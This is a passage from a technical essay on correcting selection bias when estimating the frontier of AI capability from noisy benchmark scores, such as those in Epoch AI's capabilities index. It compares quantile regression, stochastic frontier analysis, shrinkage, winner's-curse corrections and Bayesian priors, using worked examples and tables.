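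Averaging the top three scores lowers the frontier's bias but can still distort the slope, because it makes the bias more sensitive to the number of releases. If the field grows from five contenders to ten, the bias of the top-three average rises by 1.0 point, while the bias of the highest score rises by 0.8 (own calculations). The average's bias rises more because three models make up most of a field of five but are a much more select group in a field of ten.

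In Epoch AI's September table, the average of each quarter's top three models rises 14.6 points a year from the start of 2025 to June 2026 (own calculation), the same slope as the record line from January 2025. The three models are not fully independent, because in four of the six quarters two of the three places go to the standard and Pro versions of one OpenAI model. An analyst could allow each model family or company only one place, but would then be measuring the leading developers instead of the leading models.

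### Quantile regression

Taking a fixed share of models, such as the top tenth, avoids the problem of a fixed number. Quantile regression does this for a whole trend line at once. Ordinary least squares penalises a point equally for lying above or below the line, but quantile regression penalises the two sides differently. If r is the model's score minus the height of the line, then

loss = q × r, if the score is above the line
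loss = (1 − q) × |r|, if the score is below the line

The method fits the line with the smallest total loss. With q = 0.9, a point above the line adds nine times as much loss as a point the same distance below it, so about 10% of the models end up above the line. The line therefore estimates the 90th percentile of releases at each date.

A few extreme scores have little influence, since moving a point further above the line doesn't change which line fits best. Noise still raises the result, because it widens the spread of scores. For normally distributed capabilities and noise, the 90th percentile is too high by

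1.28 × (√(τ² + σ²) − τ)

With τ = 1.5 and σ = 2, that is 1.3 points, and it stays the same however many models companies release.

The bigger difficulty is that a percentile depends on every model in the dataset, including those far from the frontier. The 50 models from 2023 in Epoch's table have a 90th percentile of 118.2. Removing the 27 with 15 billion parameters or fewer raises it to 120.8 (own calculations), even though the leading models are the same. The table has no model known to be this small after 2024, so leaving small models out would raise the early part of a 90th-percentile line and make it flatter.

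Moving from the 90th percentile to the 99th brings the line closer to the frontier but leaves few models to determine it. *Inference for Extremal Conditional Quantile Models* (2009) covers such extreme cases, including the outer boundary of the data. It gives median-unbiased estimates, which are as likely to be too high as too low. But they describe the boundary of the observed scores, which are noisy for AI models, so the method can't distinguish high capability from a lucky score.

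### Stochastic frontier analysis

Economists who study how efficiently firms produce things have a method that does try to separate the two. Aigner, Lovell and Schmidt introduced stochastic frontier analysis in 1977. In its terms, a model's score is

y = f(t) + v − u

Here f(t) is the frontier at date t, v is noise that can be positive or negative, and u is the model's shortfall, which is never negative. The frontier is the score a model with no shortfall would get on an error-free test. *Robust Nonparametric Stochastic Frontier Analysis* (2024) explains that the fitted frontier typically lies above most but not all of the observations, because noise can lift a score above it.

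An analyst sees only the sum of v and u for each model, so the method separates them by the shapes of their distributions. Noise is symmetric, but shortfalls only pull scores down, so the scores have a longer tail below the average line than above it. Skewness measures this asymmetry and is negative when the lower tail is longer.

Suppose u follows a half-normal distribution, which is a bell curve centred on zero with the negative half folded over. If the bell curve's standard deviation is s, then

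average cubed residual = −0.218 s³

height of the frontier above the average line = 0.80 s

The residuals are the distances from an ordinary least-squares line. The first equation gives s, and the second shows how far to raise the line.

The method fails when the skewness is positive. The best-fitting shortfall is then zero for every model, so the frontier is the same as the ordinary regression line. *Nonparametric Tests of Tail Behavior in Stochastic Frontier Models* (2020) recommends checking the sign of the skewness first.

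AI scores have this problem. The 58 models from 2026 in Epoch's table have a skewness of +0.04 around their own trend line (own calculation). The standard method would therefore put the frontier at the level of the average release, almost 9 points below Epoch's reasoning line. The result is also unstable, because skewness estimated from 58 models has a standard error of about 0.3, and a value of −0.3 would raise the frontier by 4.4 points (own calculations).

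The likely reason is that the half-normal shape doesn't suit AI releases. Companies release many cheap, fast models that are well below the frontier by design. The half-normal shape instead makes a shortfall of zero the most common value, which would fit if most companies were trying to build the best model and just missing. Analysts could set the size of the noise from Epoch's published intervals instead of inferring it from skewness. This puts the frontier about 6 points above the average release (own calculation), which is still 2 to 3 points below Epoch's line.

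Analysts can model the shortfalls in other ways, but the choice affects the results. *Technical efficiency and inefficiency* (2019) considers a case where shortfalls take only a few separate values, as they might if companies sold models in distinct tiers. Assuming a smooth exponential distribution in that case can make both the estimated efficiencies and the rankings wrong. Results can also vary with the assumptions about the two error terms, according to *Stochastic Frontier Analysis with Generalized Errors* (2020). *Mixed Frequency Stochastic Frontier Model* (2026) replaces the random shortfall with a logistic function of other variables, which for AI models could include size and price.

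Nobody appears to have fitted a stochastic frontier to AI capability scores. Anyone who does should report how much the result depends on the assumed shapes. *Stochastic Frontier meets Breakdown Frontier* (2026) offers a way to do this by calculating how wrong both shapes could be before the data no longer support a conclusion.

### Shrinking scores before taking the maximum

For a trend, shrinkage can pull each score towards the height of a line through the model's peers on its release date:

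shrunk score = trend + λ × (score − trend), where λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

The analyst then takes the running maximum of the shrunk scores. Each model can have its own σ, and *A benchmark is a sensor* shows how much σ can vary. In its toy calculation, a score of 50% on a private set of very hard FrontierMath problems locates a model's capability to within 0.75 points, but a score of 95% only to within 4 points, because the benchmark is close to saturated. If these are standard deviations and τ = 1.5, λ is 0.80 in the first case and 0.12 in the second (own calculations), so shrinkage would remove most of a lead based on nearly perfect scores.

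Shrinkage corrects the winning model's score but overcorrects the estimate of the frontier. In the example of ten contenders with τ = 1.5 and σ = 2, the highest shrunk score equals the winner's expected capability, which is 0.9 points below the best model's capability. The highest unshrunk score was 1.5 points above it.

The peers also have to come from outside the record series. Records scatter little partly because of how the series is made, so their scatter shouldn't be used to estimate τ. The 13 reasoning records scatter around Epoch's line by only about 1.2 points, less than the measurement error of about 2 points for Claude Fable 5 (own calculations). Estimating τ from that scatter would imply no real differences, so λ would be zero and every record would move exactly onto the line.

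Zhu has used shrinkage on AI data, but Epoch AI, METR and Ho and colleagues don't use it for their frontier lines.

### A test on ten invented models

Suppose companies release ten models in ten months, each 1 point better than the last. The true frontier then rises 12 points a year. The errors in the models' scores average zero and are unrelated to release date, so a line fit to all ten scores has the correct slope and height. Any mistake in the other lines comes from how their models were selected.

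| Model | Month | True capability | Error | Score | Shrunk score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | January | 100 | +2 | 102 | 100.7 |
| B | February | 101 | −1 | 100 | 100.6 |
| C | March | 102 | −2 | 100 | 101.3 |
| D | April | 103 | +3 | 106 | 104.1 |
| E | May | 104 | −1 | 103 | 103.6 |
| F | June | 105 | −3 | 102 | 103.9 |
| G | July | 106 | 0 | 106 | 106.0 |
| H | August | 107 | +2 | 109 | 107.7 |
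| I | September | 108 | −1 | 107 | 107.6 |
| J | October | 109 | +1 | 110 | 109.4 |

The shrunk scores use λ = 0.36 and the line through all ten models. The record-setting models are A, D, H and J, none of which had a negative error.

A single set of errors could favour one method by chance, so the next table also gives the results with the sign of every error reversed, so that +2 becomes −2. The height error is the fitted line's height in October minus the true value of 109.

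| Method | Slope, points per year | Height error | Slope, errors reversed | Height error, errors reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All records | 10.5 | +1.5 | 15.3 | +2.6 |
| Records with a margin of at least 3 points | 11.8 | +2.3 | 20.8 | +5.5 |
| Top three of each five models | 10.6 | +0.5 | 11.2 | +0.9 |
| Records after shrinkage | 12.1 | +0.4 | 11.8 | 0.0 |

The ordinary record line is too high in both cases, but too flat in one and too steep in the other. Requiring a margin makes the line even higher. With the errors reversed, only A, B, E and F clear the margin, so the series ends in June and the line has to extend four months past the last data point.

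The top-three method pairs each group's average score with the average release date of the three chosen models. It cuts the height error by roughly half or more, but with ten models there are only two groups, so the slope depends on two points.

Shrinkage does best, but the example overstates how well it works because all ten models belong on the line their scores are shrunk towards. If the analyst's peer group also included weaker models and its trend lay 5 points lower, every shrunk score would fall by a further 3.2 points. The estimated slope would also be wrong if the gap between leaders and peers were changing. In Epoch's table, that gap has grown by about 2.5 points a year since the start of 2025, so shrinking towards the average release with λ = 0.36 would underestimate the frontier's slope by about 1.6 points a year (own calculation).

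### Choosing on some benchmarks and scoring on others

An analyst can keep lucky scores from inflating the trend by using half of the benchmarks to decide which models set records and fitting the line to those models' scores on the other half. The analyst can then swap the halves and average the two results. If the errors in the two halves are independent, the scores used in each fit are unbiased for the models chosen.

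However, those models are less likely to be the best ones, because halving the number of benchmarks makes the noise about 1.4 times as large. With ten contenders, τ = 1.5 and σ = 2 on the full set, the chosen model is on average 1.2 points weaker than the best one (own calculation). The line is then too low by almost as much as an ordinary running maximum is too high.

Many models have too few scores to split. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) found an average of about six scores per test-taker in a dataset similar to Epoch's that also includes human test-takers. Splitting six scores leaves three benchmarks in each half, which can't measure general capability very precisely. The two halves may also measure different abilities. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index but trailed it on software engineering, so choosing the best model on one and scoring it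 on the other would confuse specialisation with luck.

Splitting the benchmarks into two halves also doesn't remove errors common to both. If a company tunes a model to public benchmarks, its scores will be too high on all of them, so private benchmarks make a better second half. The comparison of open-weight models on public and private tests is close to this method, although it measured a lag rather than the slope of the frontier.

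### Estimates designed for winners

Statisticians have also developed methods that keep all the data and correct for the fact that a particular candidate won. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey set out a well-known version in 2024. Such methods look for the true capability that would make the observed score unsurprising, given that the model won.

Let x be the winning score and r the score it had to beat. Before the comparison, x could have been anything, but the analyst only calls the model a winner if x is above r. For independent normal errors, the median-unbiased estimate of its true capability is the value of θ that solves

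Φ((θ − x)/σ) / Φ((θ − r)/σ) = 1/2

The left side is the chance that a model with capability θ scores above x, given that it scores above r.

Applied to two of Epoch's records, the formula gives very different corrections (own calculations, assuming independent errors):

| Record | Score | Lead over previous record | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 3.2 | 161.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 0.8 | 159.4 |

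GPT-5.5 Pro won by a wide margin, so there is little need to attribute its win to luck. Claude Fable 5 won narrowly, and its estimate falls by 3 points. Its 90% interval becomes much wider, spanning about 147 to 165, because a much weaker model that happened to win would probably also have won narrowly. *Location Characteristics of Conditional Selective Confidence Intervals via Polyhedral Methods* (2025) reports a similar pattern for results that pass a significance test. When the evidence is only moderately strong, the corrected estimate is lower than the ordinary one and its interval is wider.

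An interval that wide is of little use, and it doesn't reflect much of what people know about Claude Fable 5. The 2024 method therefore includes a hybrid procedure that, according to *Valuing Winners*, limits the length of the interval near ties. When selection makes little difference, a correction may be unnecessary. *Inference on effect size after multiple hypothesis testing* (2025) describes cases where the corrected intervals converge to the ordinary ones.

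Newer methods suit AI data better. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) presents a "zoom correction" that allows for any dependence between candidates. This matters because errors in AI scores are partly shared. The correction also works for the top k winners and for near-winners. *Flexible Inference for Winners with Conditional Validity* (Bakshi, Gao and colleagues, 2026) corrects the estimates by adding controlled randomness to the selection, and lists estimating the abilities of top-ranked models on leaderboards as an application.

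All of these methods apply to selected candidates at one point in time. They are not enough to correct a frontier slope, because each record depends on the scores before it. Correcting each record separately and then fitting a line to the results would not remove that dependence. The frontier lines from Epoch AI and METR use none of these corrections.

### What Epoch's 500 resampled frontiers show

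Epoch AI does account for uncertainty in the scores. Its prediction interval comes from 500 resampled versions of the index, each with its own frontier line with intercept a, slope b and typical scatter s around the line. Epoch averages the 500 predictions:

chance that the next record at date t is below x = average of F((x − a − bt) / s)

F is the Student t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but has heavier tails when a line is fitted to few points. The 90% prediction interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of the combined distribution.

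The interval doesn't correct the upward bias, because of a general property of maximums:

average of the highest score ≥ highest of the average scores

Averaging the highest score over 500 noisy versions therefore gives a precise estimate of an inflated number.

Resampling in fact makes the inflation worse. The published scores already contain noise, and each resampled version adds more:

resampled score = true capability + original noise + new noise

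If the two kinds of noise are independent and each has standard deviation σ, their combined standard deviation is √2 × σ. For ten equally good models with σ = 2, the published maximum is 3.1 points too high on average, and the average resampled maximum is 4.4 points too high (own calculation). Epoch draws its central line through the published scores, so the extra inflation affects only the interval.

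Epoch's interval is lopsided at recent dates, extending 3 points below the line and 5 above it on 9 June 2026. Repeatedly selecting lucky scores would cause this, but so would uncertainty about how far to stretch the scale above GPT-5's 150. In September 2024 the interval extends slightly further below the line than above it, so selection can't be the whole explanation.

Some upward bias is appropriate when predicting the next published record, because that record will probably be partly due to luck too. The bias matters when someone uses the trend line to estimate the best model's true capability, for instance to judge when AI will be able to do a certain job.

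Analysts can also use the resampled scores to partly correct the bias. The average resampled maximum exceeds the published maximum by roughly the amount that a round of noise adds, so they can subtract this difference from the published maximum. In the example with ten equal models, this lowers the bias from 3.1 to 1.8 points (own calculation), which leaves more than half of it in place. The correction is easy to make with access to the 500 samples.

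### Bayesian scores and flat priors

A Bayesian analysis can remove the bias, provided it makes suitable assumptions about how capable models are likely to be. It starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible capabilities before any scores are considered. Combining the prior with the scores gives a posterior distribution, and each draw from it is one complete set of capabilities consistent with the data.

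An analyst can take the highest capability in each posterior draw and average these maximums over the draws. If the prior matches the real spread of capabilities, the result is neither too high nor too low on average. The posterior shrinks each model's estimate towards its peers, and the draws restore the right amount of real variation between models. This avoids the 0.9-point underestimate that comes from taking the maximum of the shrunk scores.

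The result depends on the prior, as the example of ten contenders with τ = 1.5 and σ = 2 shows (own calculations):

| Estimate of the best model's capability | Average error, points |
|---|---|
| Highest published score | +1.5 |
| Highest shrunk score | −0.9 |
| Average maximum over posterior draws, correct prior | 0 |
| Average maximum over posterior draws, flat prior | +2.6 |

A flat prior treats all capabilities within a wide range as equally likely. It doesn't pull extreme scores toward the average, so each draw is roughly the published score plus more noise. Taking the maximum of these draws has the same problem as taking the maximum of Epoch's resampled datasets.

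Epoch's November 2026 index uses a prior of this kind. According to Epoch AI, every model's capability has a uniform prior from −50 to 50 on an internal scale, before conversion to ECI points. A model's published ECI is the mean of its posterior distribution. Epoch learns shared scales for the benchmarks' slopes and noise levels, so estimates for one benchmark can draw on the others, but it doesn't learn a shared scale for the models' capabilities.

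The change of method therefore doesn't correct the frontier for selection. The treatment of perfect scores that Tim H criticised may even affect estimates for the strongest models more than before. Epoch replaces a perfect score with 99.9%, which implies very high capability, and a flat prior doesn't pull that estimate down.

Flat priors are still a reasonable choice for a public index. With them, Epoch makes no assumptions about how capability depends on release date, organisation or compute. If Epoch shrank each score towards a rising trend, that trend would be partly built into the index that analysts use to test it, and a real acceleration would look smaller than it was. Unshrunk scores are also easier to reuse, because an analyst can treat each published score and its interval as a noisy measurement and apply a prior suited to the question.

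The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab has already combined a more informative prior with a running maximum. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, a post on its research blog, splits capability into four skills and estimates them from benchmark scores. The prior assumes that each release in a family, such as Claude Opus, will probably improve on the one before, and that the expected gain is larger after a longer wait. The scores can override this assumption. To forecast, the lab takes the running maximum separately in each posterior draw and extends it at its recent rate.

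The family assumption made the index better at predicting scores that the lab had left out, while a prior that only ranked groups of human test-takers made almost no difference. But the family assumption pulls each model towards an improvement on its predecessor, not towards the average of its current rivals. When a new model has few scores, this assumption alone can produce a record. The lab saw this risk in one of its four skills, answering older question sets. No frontier model had been tested on the benchmarks that define that skill most clearly, so recent models' positions came from the prior, and the lab made no forecast for the skill.
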